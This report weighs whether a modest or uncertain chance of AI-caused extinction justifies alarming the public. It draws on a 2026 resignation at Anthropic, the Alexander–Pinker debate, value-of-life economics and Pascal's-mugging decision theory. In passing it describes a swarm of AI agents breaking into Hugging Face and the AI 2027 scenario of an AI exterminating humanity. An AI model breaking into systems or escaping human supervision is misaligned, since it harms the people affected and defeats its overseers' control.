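# Does a Small Chance of AI Catastrophe Justify Alarming the Public?

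## The question and the public dispute of autumn 2026

Some of the people who build artificial intelligence (AI) think that future AI systems could kill every human being. Human extinction, or any other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects, would be an existential catastrophe, and the chance of one is an existential risk. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether the danger is real. A narrower dispute is whether anyone should try to frighten the public about it if the chance is modest or just very uncertain. In September 2026, a resignation at the AI company Anthropic brought both disputes to national television.

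### Terms

People in the field like to express the danger as a number called p(doom), which the journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, explains as the probability that the machines we are building will doom our species. The number is a stated belief, not a measurement. Two people who quote the same figure may also mean different things. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which over half gave at least a 10 per cent chance to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Some people could survive such disempowerment. The blogger Noah Smith (2026), in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion*, quotes survey results in which the median answer was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question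 was worded. The average was between 15 and 20 per cent because a minority gave very high estimates. A p(doom) is therefore of little use unless it specifies the outcome and the period it covers.

Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. If a house worth $300,000 has a 1-in-1,000 chance of burning down in a given year, the expected loss is $300 a year. An owner who thinks a fire very unlikely may still buy insurance, even for somewhat more than $300, because the loss would ruin her. The argument for raising the alarm starts by applying the same calculation to the death of everyone, where even a small probability yields an enormous expected loss.

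The comparison with insurance is imperfect because telling millions of people that AI may kill them could raise or lower the chance of catastrophe, whereas paying a premium does not change the chance of a fire. This report therefore distinguishes first-order effects, which are whatever AI itself does to people, from second-order effects, which are what a warning does to people, institutions and the course of events, whether or not the warning is true. A warning might lead to a safety law, but it might also persuade people that nothing is worth doing. The Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker raised this worry in his book *Enlightenment Now* (2018), in a passage on "the drumbeat of doom" that *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker’s Chapter “Existential Threats”* quotes and disputes. A warning backfires when its second-order effects make the catastrophe it describes more likely.

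Here, "alarm" means public messages meant to make people feel that the danger is grave and urgent, and "precautions" means measures such as research, testing and regulation. The two often occur together, but it is possible to support one without the other. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026), an editorial of 12 October, supports precautions but not alarm. It denies that experts agree on extinction scenarios and attributes the recent misbehaviour of AI systems mostly to lax oversight and engineering flaws. It still calls for outside audits, continuous monitoring, confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities to the US government, clearer liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

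### Three questions that people run together

The dispute involves three questions: whether the risk is real, whether it warrants precautions, and whether it warrants alarming the public. Much of the disagreement comes from treating an answer to one as an answer to all three.

Inexpensive precautions against a catastrophe require the least agreement about its odds. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026) cites a 2019 report, convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, that warned of a respiratory pathogen that could kill 50 to 80 million people. The report estimated that adequate preparation would cost $1–2 per person per year in most countries. Someone could consider this a bargain without thinking a pandemic likely that year, but governments mostly did not pay for it. The essay calls for far more spending on defences against catastrophes of this kind. It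 also argues that the warnings of human extinction from AI are sincere but wrong, and that they are bad for AI safety.

Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* reaches a similar mixture of answers for different reasons. Its two writers have spent their careers on environmental controversies and claim no expertise in AI. The essay doubts that AI systems act on motives of their own, but argues that software need not be autonomous to do terrible damage in the hands of governments or criminals, so companies and governments must prepare for it. Smith, by contrast, says yes on all three counts: he takes the risk of extinction seriously, wants laboratories and viruses under tighter control, and wrote his September essay partly to suggest how to make the general public more worried.

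A person can believe that the danger is large, work hard on precautions and still avoid alarming anyone. If the account that follows is right, a fair number of people inside the AI companies had been doing roughly that.

### The Coxon resignation

On Tuesday 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, left Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, and explained why in a thread on X. He had worked for three years on pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast body of data, at OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence, AI that far outthinks humans. The line that spread furthest, quoted in IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, was his claim that AI's own makers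 sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 125 million views, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. Coxon had been at Anthropic for only four months and left two months before his shares would have vested.

He criticized the two companies for different reasons. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic researcher quits over ‘out of control’ AI fears* reports that he thought many people at OpenAI had failed to grasp the stakes, while people at Anthropic understood them and raced anyway because they trusted nobody else to be careful. He also claimed that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press and express fear in private. This is one man's account of his colleagues, and it does not establish why they hold back. Some may have judged that alarm does harm, and others may have disliked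 sounding odd.

Two of his former colleagues backed him in public. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, known as alignment science, replied that he and others really do believe AI could kill all humans. He personally put the chance at over 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that the company was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who works on the oversight of AI systems at Anthropic, wrote a post speaking for himself and not for the company. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* (2026) reproduces the start of it. A day after the resignation, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's figure was "not unreasonable", according to Philip Ball's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*.

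The two statements at the centre of the episode differ more than the coverage might suggest. Coxon spoke of the end of the decade and gave no probability, while Hubinger gave a probability of over 10 per cent for a period that runs to 2036. Combining them produces "over 10 per cent by 2030", which neither man said. Both said that today's models pose no threat of extinction. Coxon told CNN that the worst they could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. He feared later systems that improve themselves faster than people can supervise them, and he asked for coordination between companies and possibly a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told Axios, in remarks that Mint repeats, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat a competitor. This is milder than the thread, but the two are compatible if he found the race itself irresponsible.

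This resignation drew much more notice than earlier ones. Smith's examples include Hinton, who left Google in 2023 over the same fears, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024. Ball agrees that such resignations were not new. He thinks the AI industry has imposed the whole extinction story on the public and that journalists barely questioned where the claims came from. Both men are guessing about why this resignation drew more attention. Smith points to an AI system's solution of a famous mathematics problem and to an incident in July 2026, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. Ball suggests a last straw after a long build-up of unease.

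The political response was quick. Barack Obama urged Democrats to attend to AI risk, and Senator Bernie Sanders began drafting a bill to ban superintelligence, with prison sentences of 20 years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and the heads of rival companies agreed with him. Within weeks AI executives signed a voluntary commitment at the White House to internal controls and outside audits. In *Trump and the AI Safety Vibe Shift, With Robert Wright*, the podcast host Liron Shapira speaks of a "Coxon moment", but Wright gives most of the credit for the response to the swarm of agents. Amodei's stated reasons partly support Wright, since by Smith's account he cited the attack on Hugging Face and the prospect of AI that improves itself. Coxon's warning and the incidents came so close together that the episode cannot show how much an alarm achieves by itself.

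### The exchange between Alexander and Pinker

Alexander and Pinker, two well-known writers who agree about most other things, then quarrelled over the question. Alexander had co-written *AI 2027*, a forecast from April 2025 with an ending in which AI exterminates humanity. Pinker had doubted such scenarios in print since 2018. On 20 September, annoyed by some of Pinker's social-media posts, Alexander challenged him on X to a public debate, anywhere and at any time. The debate was to include an audience vote and a wager, which Shapira's notes list as $5,000 against $1,000.

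Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, declined on 26 September. He wrote that competitive debates are a spectator sport and a poor way to find the truth, and that a bet should be about a checkable prediction, not about who persuades an audience. He apologised for any offence he had given but still called most of the extinction scenarios preposterous. According to IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news item that draws on a report by the technology site The Decoder, Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and poorly constrained AI agents seriously. He thinks careful safety engineering under independent oversight will help against these risks, but talk of doom will not. He also admits that he underestimated how capable language models would become and did not expect AI companies to release their products so recklessly. In the terms set out above, he supports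 precautions but rejects alarm and most claims of extinction.

Alexander replied on his blog, *Astral Codex Ten*. He conceded that debates are bad for finding the truth, but said his purpose had always been to make Pinker answer for public writing on the subject that he considered dishonourable. He then addressed the four arguments in Pinker's letter. One is that "doomer" scenarios treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow into omniscience, when any real intelligence is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers that he needs no theory of intelligence to argue that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that its successors will be more intelligent still, and that nobody has given a good reason why progress should stop just short of the human level. He also cites some evidence that machine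 ability does behave rather like a single quantity, including a study by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which one factor explained about 80 per cent of the variation in AI systems' scores on any given test.

This is a strong reply to anyone who expects the improvement to stop soon. It does not address whether a more intelligent system would want to harm anyone, or whether the public should be alarmed. A reader could accept all of Alexander's reply and still agree with Pinker that frightening people is a mistake.

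In June, Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 20 per cent and said he wanted better safety research and an international agreement to slow development. His post of 15 October addressed other opponents, who consider the warnings a corporate ploy.

The longest piece in the exchange is Pinker's essay of 23 November, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (Pinker, 2026). It opens with the extermination scene from *AI 2027*, in which the AI releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities and drones kill the survivors. Pinker insists that this is more than a thought experiment to Alexander, who has at different times put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at one in five and at one in three. He points out that the forecast's most likely year, 2027, was then about six weeks away, though he acknowledges that the forecasters' median dates were later. The point about timing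 is a little unfair, because the killing in the passage he quotes happens in mid-2030, so the arrival of 2027 could not disprove the forecast of extinction.

The argument continued on 27 November, when Michael Shermer (2026) had Pinker on his podcast. In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*, they discussed whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power and where the precise-sounding odds of extinction come from. Around the same time, Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, wrote that superintelligence was arriving and that people might lose control of it. In response, Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports, Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence, and Sanders cited Hinton, who has estimated a 10 to 20 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity.

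### The three positions

Advocates of alarm argue that even a modest chance of AI killing everyone is reason enough to warn the public bluntly. Critics argue that such warnings also cause fear, fatalism, lost credibility, a faster AI race, and violence, and that these effects may outweigh the good, whatever the size of the risk. A third group says people should judge the warning by whether it is true.

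## The expected-value case for raising the alarm

Written out in full, the case for alarming the public about AI has five premises:

1. The probability that AI will kill everyone is not negligible.
2. The loss would be enormous.
3. People can act to lower the probability.
4. Alarming the public will bring about that action.
5. The side effects of the alarm are small beside the expected loss.

If all five claims are true, people who know about the danger should sound the alarm. The first three support precautions, as long as the precautions cost less than the harm they prevent. To justify alarm, an advocate also has to believe that frightening people makes them act usefully and does little harm. A higher p(doom) does not show that voters, companies or governments will react well.

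### Counting only people alive today

About 8.2 billion people are alive today. A 1 per cent chance that AI kills them all amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and a 0.1 per cent chance amounts to 8.2 million. The Stanford economist Charles Jones, in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), puts the worldwide death toll of Covid-19 at more than 7 million, so even the smaller figure is comparable to the toll of the pandemic.

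A 1 per cent risk that everybody dies leaves a 99 per cent chance that humanity survives. Treating that gamble as equal to 82 million certain deaths is a choice, and it becomes harder to defend as the probability shrinks towards zero, as in the Pascal's mugging thought experiment.

The usual wording of the premise about side effects is flawed because it compares them with the whole expected loss of 82 million lives, even though an alarm would not remove all of it. If an alarm cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.99 per cent, it would save 820,000 lives in expectation, and its side effects would have to be small compared with that number.

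The argument so far counts only people already born. Longtermists, who give great weight to the long-run future, argue that extinction would also prevent an enormous number of potential people from living good lives. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley raise two objections to basing government policy on that argument. First, many people do not believe it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. Second, people who do believe this would have to support extreme sacrifices for minute reductions in risk, such as sealed underground colonies whose residents train to rebuild civilisation, or cuts to Social Security and medical care. A democratic government that imposed such sacrifices would soon lose the support of most of its voters.

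The case for raising the alarm also depends on whether future lives count. If trillions of them depend on the outcome, hardly any amount of panic, lost trust or bad law can outweigh a slight reduction in the risk. If only people alive today count, the benefit of the alarm is limited, and somebody has to estimate the harms.

### What governments pay to save a life

Governments already put a price on small risks of death, for instance when they decide whether to build a safer road junction. Economists call this price the value of a statistical life. If each of 10,000 people would pay $1,000 to cut their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death, so the value of a statistical life for that group is $10 million. Agencies estimate the figure by asking people what they would pay, or by observing what they spend on smoke alarms and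 how much extra pay they demand for dangerous work. For 2021 the US Department of Transportation used $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million, and two other federal agencies used slightly more than $12 million.

A 1 per cent chance that AI kills all of the roughly 330 million Americans means 3.3 million expected deaths. At $11.8 million each, those deaths come to $39 trillion, more than the country produces in a year. At a 0.1 per cent chance, the figure is $3.9 trillion. Both figures are the value of removing the risk completely, which nobody knows how to do.

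Shulman and Thornley therefore put a monetary value on reducing the risk. They consider a package of measures against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters, and define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's risk estimates for the next hundred years: 10 per cent for AI, 3 per cent for engineered pandemics and 5 per cent for full-scale nuclear war. Together these make about 17 per cent for the century. If the risk is the same in every decade, it is 1.85 per cent for the next ten years. The average American's chance of dying in such a catastrophe this decade is then about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

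Shulman and Thornley project that the package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years and expect it to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. They define a catastrophe as killing at least five-ninths of the world's population, so a cut of that size saves 181,500 American lives in expectation. To be cautious, they value each life at only $7 million and discount the resulting $1.27 trillion by 7 per cent a year, as if every benefit arrived at the end of the decade. This leaves $646 billion. About 80 per cent of that, $517 billion, goes to Americans alive in 2025, so the benefits exceed the costs even if nobody else is counted. With assumptions they find more realistic (a cut of 0.5 points, $11.8 million a life and a discount rate of 3 per cent), the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

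The weak point is the figure of 0.1 percentage points. To support it, Shulman and Thornley imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and judge that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. That is a low bar, but it is still a judgement, not a measurement. The figure also covers the whole package, very little of which concerns AI. Of roughly $320 billion in itemised costs, at most $10 billion is for AI safety and governance, and nearly all the rest is for defences against pandemics.

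This reasoning predates the current worry about AI. Richard Posner, an American judge, published *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* in 2004. Jones credits him with using the value of life to argue that people should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid various existential risks. Shulman and Thornley cite Posner as a precedent for their own argument. They add that he also saw that placing a high value on unborn generations leads to measures that demand large sacrifices from the present generation.

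### How much to spend on AI

Jones asks how much a country should spend to reduce the danger from AI alone. In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) describes the two disasters Jones has in mind. Somebody might use AI to engineer a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligent AI might wipe people out itself, perhaps without malice.

Jones first compares AI risk with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3 per cent. Americans gave up nearly 4 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP) by cutting back their activity to avoid the disease. Many experts think the catastrophic risk from advanced AI over the next decade is at least as large. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than the roughly $85,000 that the United States produces per person in a year. Jones uses the Covid-19 comparison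 only to show that people have given up a lot to avoid a risk of this size, not to claim that 4 per cent of GDP was the right amount.

He then builds a model in which the danger comes once, at the end of a period of several years. If each of *N* people spends *x* on prevention, the probability of extinction is

δ(*x*) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀*e*^(−α*Nx*)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α governs how quickly the risk falls as spending rises. The baseline case assumes a 1 per cent risk that arrives after ten years, half of which spending can remove. Spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of that removable part. The baseline gives no weight to future generations.

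On these assumptions, Jones calculates that the best policy is to spend 15.8 per cent of GDP every year. Halving the initial risk, or halving the value of a life, lowers this to 8.3 per cent. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, it falls to 5.9 per cent. If the country also cares about future people equal in number to the present population, it rises to 29.5 per cent. Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including an initial risk anywhere between zero and 2 per cent. The average result was 8.1 per cent of GDP. The best policy was to spend at least 1 per cent in about 65 per cent of the runs, and nothing at all in a third of them.

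These percentages are hard to reconcile with the value of life Jones starts from. Spending 15.8 per cent of $85,000 every year for ten years costs about $134,000 a person. In the baseline, that spending lowers the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The March 2025 draft appears to measure the value of a life in years of consumption but count ten years of spending as one. If all ten years are counted, the baseline programme costs about four times what the risk reduction is worth.

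At the values government agencies place on a life, eliminating a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. Whether a country should spend large sums on AI risk depends on how much the spending would reduce that risk, which nobody has measured.

### The one-in-a-thousand argument

Supporters of AI safety often say that even someone who puts the risk at one in a thousand should back the work. In one version, humanity's survival is valued at $1 quadrillion, about ten years of world output, so removing a 0.1 per cent chance of extinction is worth $1 trillion. But that is the value of removing the entire risk, and no one promises that a programme will do that. In Jones's model, with the other baseline values unchanged, a risk of 0.1 per cent justifies no spending. Counting the costs in full would strengthen that result.

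Shulman and Thornley are more encouraging, largely because they expect spending to reduce risk more. They assume that $400 billion, about 1.4 per cent of one year's American output, would remove roughly 5 per cent of the total risk. In Jones's baseline, the same money would remove about 0.5 per cent. Neither assumption rests on evidence about AI. The first few billion dollars would probably reduce risk more than later billions, since researchers can begin with cheap tests and neglected problems. Jones's assumption about what a whole year's GDP would achieve is therefore a poor guide to what a few billion would.

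Shulman and Thornley's cautious valuation implies that removing a risk of 0.1 percentage points is worth $646 billion to Americans. Spending $10 billion on AI safety would pay for itself if it removed about a sixty-fifth of that risk. So a person who puts the danger at one in a thousand has good reason to support a $10 billion programme, provided she thinks the research has a fair chance of working. The same reasoning would not support a $1 trillion programme, which would cost more than removing the whole risk is worth.

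### How much risk to accept for growth

The calculations so far leave out what people might gain from AI. In an earlier paper, *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asks what risk would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10 per cent a year but came with a one-time chance of killing everyone. In his summary, he says that relatively large risks can be worth taking if AI also reduces mortality, a result he calls surprising.

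Mortality matters so much because as people get richer, extra income means less to them and they have more to lose by dying. Faster growth alone may therefore be a poor reason to risk one's life. A cure for cancer is a much better reason, because it prevents early deaths, and a person can compare the years of life she might gain directly with the years she might lose.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They study transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people can. In their model, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to reduce the risk of extinction, and would often choose not to develop such AI at all if the risk could not fall to zero. They report that this preference reverses only if utility is unbounded, meaning there is no limit to how good a year of life can become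 as people grow richer. A rich enough future can then outweigh a real chance of extinction. Even then, the planner would spend heavily on safety.

The results of both models also depend on which alternatives they include. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs and a Summary for Non-economists* extends Jones's question by considering that society could pause deployment to work on safety and that the economy could grow without advanced AI. The case for accepting a high risk is weaker if people can have some of the growth without taking that risk.

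AI's possible benefits make the claim about side effects more important to the case for alarm. If AI would cure diseases and public fear delays it by ten years, that fear also delays the cures, and some people who might have lived will die. The expected-value calculation should include those deaths, though the delay may still be worthwhile.

### Whether deep uncertainty is a reason for calm

Every calculation above starts from a probability, and Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, doubts that anyone has one worth using. In an essay from his blog, *Marginal Revolution*, reprinted by The Free Press as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023), he observes that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had any real idea of the changes to come. He recommends "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is fairly unlikely. He also thinks that arguing about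 the future at length makes people too pessimistic, because it is much easier to describe destruction than to see how a changed world would function.

Alexander answered Cowen in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, on Astral Codex Ten. The fallacy is to reason that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. At the time, Alexander estimated the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, higher than the 20 per cent he gave in June 2026. He stressed that this left about two chances in three of avoiding extinction, but he objected to inferring safety from uncertainty. He could not find a strong version of Cowen's argument, so he constructed three and answered each.

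Perhaps Cowen means that inventions almost never kill everyone, so people should assume that AI will not either. Alexander replies that if an alien starship 100 miles long were on its way to Earth, nobody would conclude that it must be safe just because nobody had experience of such a thing. Past cases can also support opposite conclusions, depending on which ones AI is compared to, and choosing between them takes an argument about AI itself. The extinction rate is about zero for the hundred or so major inventions since farming began, but Alexander puts it at about 100 per cent for the dozen or so occasions on which a more intelligent species succeeded an earlier human relative.

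The second reading treats extinction as one of a hundred possible futures and so gives it a probability of about 1 per cent. But those futures need not be equally likely, and anyone can make extinction look less likely by inventing more of them. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders, but listing these possibilities does not make their ship any safer. The last reading gives any claim without proof a probability of zero. Alexander recalls doctors who said early in the Covid-19 pandemic that there was no evidence of the virus spreading between people, when nobody had yet looked for any.

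He is right that ignorance does not make a thing safe, but it does not make it dangerous either. His post offers no argument for 33 per cent except that he says he has thought about the question a lot. He also says that somebody totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 per cent probability. That rule runs into the difficulty he has just pointed out. If we divide the future into "AI kills everyone" and "it does not", extinction gets a probability of a half, but this falls to a third if we add the possibility that AI kills many people but not all, and treat all three as equally likely.

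Cowen's essay contains a better argument, which none of the three reconstructions addresses. He imagines a reader asking whether he would board a plane if he were radically uncertain that it could land. He replies that nobody can stay on the ground. He argues that the long period of American dominance and slow technological change is ending whatever people decide about AI, so they can only choose between different uncertain futures. AI at least offers large benefits, in his view, including help with other existential risks. He sees no prospect of international cooperation and does not want China to develop advanced AI first.

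This challenges the premise that people can lower the probability of catastrophe, at least by slowing down. It still allows for making AI safer in other ways, and Cowen supports alignment work and has helped fund it. His pessimism about cooperation looks a little less secure since September 2026, when the heads of rival AI companies endorsed a coordinated slowdown, though endorsing one is far from carrying it out.

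Cowen has also challenged people who fear AI to turn their fears into predictions an investor could use. The newsletter Slow Boring replies that investment advice from people worried about safety has been mostly optimistic and often good, such as buying shares in the chip maker Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic that pays partly in stock. This advice is consistent with their fears because they expect AI to become enormously powerful before it becomes deadly. A bet on extinction would be pointless because nobody would be left to collect.

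According to the description of a podcast interview that Cowen posted as *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), he also thinks the worriers need a more convincing case and are too willing to reduce freedom and empower the state for the sake of an uncertain risk. The economic models cannot supply that case, because they take the probability as an input. Advocates of alarm have to answer the objection about freedom directly, since a frightened public may accept restrictions it would otherwise refuse.

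### From precautions to alarm

Few of the measures on Shulman and Thornley's list require anyone to be afraid. The list includes prototype vaccines, better protective equipment, keeping AI out of nuclear command, and research into how AI systems work internally. Shulman and Thornley want to persuade governments with cost-benefit analysis, which officials already use. They think voters would accept the resulting policies because voters would pay little more than their own safety is worth to them.

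An advocate of alarm can reply that officials have had this argument since at least 2004 and have mostly not acted on it. Shulman and Thornley themselves say that the United States is seriously underspending. They call $20 million in federal grants for AI safety research a promising step, but their own proposed budget for AI is as much as $10 billion over a decade. Competition is another obstacle, because companies and countries in a race have reason to cut corners, and those that most underestimate the danger are the most likely to release a dangerous system. Jones points out that AI companies impose risks on everyone else and that the market will not correct this on its own. If the remedy is a law that powerful companies dislike, politicians may not pass it without support from worried voters.

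So alarm could plausibly help, but the failure of quiet persuasion is weak evidence that frightening people would succeed. Politicians might respond with a useful safety law, pass a hasty and useless one, or only talk about the problem. Alexander's 2023 post ends by joking that American society is superb at strangling innovation and now has a problem that only obstructionists, overactive regulators and anti-technology zealots can solve. Such a coalition might stop dangerous experiments, but it might equally stop medical uses of AI and leave the dangerous experiments alone.

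The expected-value case also requires that raising the alarm do more good than the same people could do by briefing legislators, publishing the results of safety tests or doing the research themselves. If a campaign raised the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point instead of lowering it, the 820,000 expected lives would count against it. The value of a life and the size of the population are the same in both cases, so an advocate can't use either to decide whether to begin.

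## When a probability is too small or too uncertain to act on

The case for alarm rests on multiplying the probability of an AI catastrophe by an enormous loss. Some critics say that a tiny probability should never settle what people do, however large the loss. Others say that nobody has a probability reliable enough to use in the calculation. These objections are often raised together, but they need different answers because a person can hold one without the other. She could fully trust a figure of one in a billion and still refuse to act on it, or she could suspect that the danger from AI is large and distrust every number she has read.

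### Pascal's mugging

*Pascal's mugging*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009), presents the worry about tiny probabilities as a short comic dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal, the seventeenth-century mathematician, to hand over his wallet, which holds 10 livres, and promises to repay him many times over the next day. Pascal allows that there may be one chance in 1,000 that a stranger would keep such a promise, so the mugger offers him 2,000 times the money. Pascal replies that he would rate the chance of getting 20,000 livres much lower, because he doubts the man has that much.

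The mugger then claims to come from the Seventh Dimension and to have magical powers that can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that this is true and that the man will keep his word at one in 10 quadrillion (10¹⁶). He values his 10 livres at one happy day. The mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Multiplying that number by the probability gives 100 expected happy days in exchange for one. Pascal can find no flaw in the arithmetic and gives up his wallet.

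Bostrom's Pascal is vulnerable to the mugger because he thinks twice as many happy days are exactly twice as good, without limit, and he has no aversion to risk. The story involves no infinite values, unlike the real Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward in heaven outweighs any finite loss from believing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known advocates of alarm about AI, had named the problem in a 2007 blog post. In his version, as the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts it, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people, which is closer to the argument about extinction.

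One argument for keeping the wallet starts from Pascal's own remark about the 20,000 livres, which Bostrom's mugger never disputes, as Baumann (2009) observes in *Counting on numbers*. If a promise ten times as large is at least ten times less believable, the mugger gains nothing by raising the offer. This works well for money, but it is harder to say why making a magical promise ten times larger should also make it ten times less credible. The argument fails if credibility falls even slightly more slowly than the promise grows.

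Pascal could also reply that he has no more reason to expect a reward for paying than for refusing, because some other sorcerer might reward people who stand up to muggers. If the two possibilities are about equally likely, they cancel out, leaving only the loss of his wallet. The same reply applies to a campaign of alarm that seems as likely to raise the risk of catastrophe as to lower it.

### A chain of good trades

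Most people would walk away from the mugger, but it is difficult to state a general rule that permits this and also gives sensible advice in other cases. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that every such rule has a consequence that is hard to accept.

In one thought experiment, a woman on her deathbed has a ticket that guarantees one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives her ten years with probability 0.999. The trade looks excellent, since she gets ten times as much life and gives up only 0.1% of her chance. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², or about 0.998. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999, so after *n* trades her ticket gives her 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ.

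| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Chance that the ticket works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 100 | 1 followed by 100 zeros | about 90% |
| 1,000 | 1 followed by 1,000 zeros | about 37% |
| 10,000 | 1 followed by 10,000 zeros | about 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 1 followed by 50,000 zeros | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each trade seemed worthwhile when she made it, but together they exchanged a certain year of life for almost certain death that night. Beckstead and Thomas identify three ways to respond.

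She can accept all the trades. This is called recklessness, the view that a gamble with any chance of winning, however tiny, is better than any sure good, however great, if its finite prize is large enough. A reckless person has very little defence against Pascal's mugger. She would also prefer the slightest chance of an infinite reward to any finite certainty, so she would have to weigh each ordinary choice by its chance of leading to heaven.

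She can refuse to trade at some point, which Beckstead and Thomas call timidity. That seems excessively cautious, because she would be turning down a ticket only 0.1 per cent less likely to work than her own, even if it offered a trillion times as many years, or any other finite number.

Or she can say that each ticket is better than the one before and still deny that the last is better than the first. This breaks transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B, and B better than C, then A is better than C. Without it she cannot rank her options. A trader could charge her a small fee for each swap to a ticket she prefers, and eventually return her to her original ticket with less money.

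Timidity also has implausible implications, though it may at first look like the least bad choice. Beckstead and Thomas describe a raffle with a 10 per cent chance of saving 1,000 lives. Suppose the organisers change it so that a winning ticket saves 10,000 people, but one winning ticket in a hundred malfunctions and saves only 999. Nearly everyone would prefer this. The organisers then make the same kind of change again, so that a winning ticket saves 100,000 people, or 998 in the rare malfunction. After 1,000 such steps, the malfunction saves nobody, and the raffle offers a 9.9 per cent chance of saving an unimaginable number of people. A timid theory can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, although every step was a clear improvement.

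The most natural defence of timidity is that value has an upper limit. Once a prize is close to that limit, making it larger adds almost no value, so even a slight extra risk is not worth taking. But how close the world is to the limit may depend on how many good lives exist elsewhere. Beckstead and Thomas object that the value of helping people on Earth should not shrink because a great many good things happened in remote galaxies long ago.

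The philosopher Hayden Wilkinson makes a similar objection in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022). He uses "fanaticism" to mean almost exactly what Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness. He admits that its verdicts are hard to accept but argues that the alternatives are worse. Someone who rejects it might have to find out how good life was in ancient Egypt before deciding which charity to support today, because her choice could depend on how much value the world already contained. This is a serious objection to ceilings on value, but it does not oblige anyone to pay the mugger. It concerns how to act on a given probability and leaves open whether the mugger's story deserves a probability of even one in 10 quadrillion.

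The paradox concerns goods that can grow without limit, so it matters most to longtermists, who also count future people. An advocate of alarm who counts only people alive today has at most 8.2 billion lives to consider. She can compare a small chance of losing them with other harms without taking a view on prizes with 10,000 zeros.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

A blunter rule is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton defends it in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) and calls it Nicolausian discounting, after the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli, who suggested it in a 1714 letter. The French naturalist Buffon later proposed a threshold of one in 10,000. He took this to be roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on any given day, a risk he thought such men ignore. With that threshold, Pascal can ignore the mugger's story about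 the Seventh Dimension.

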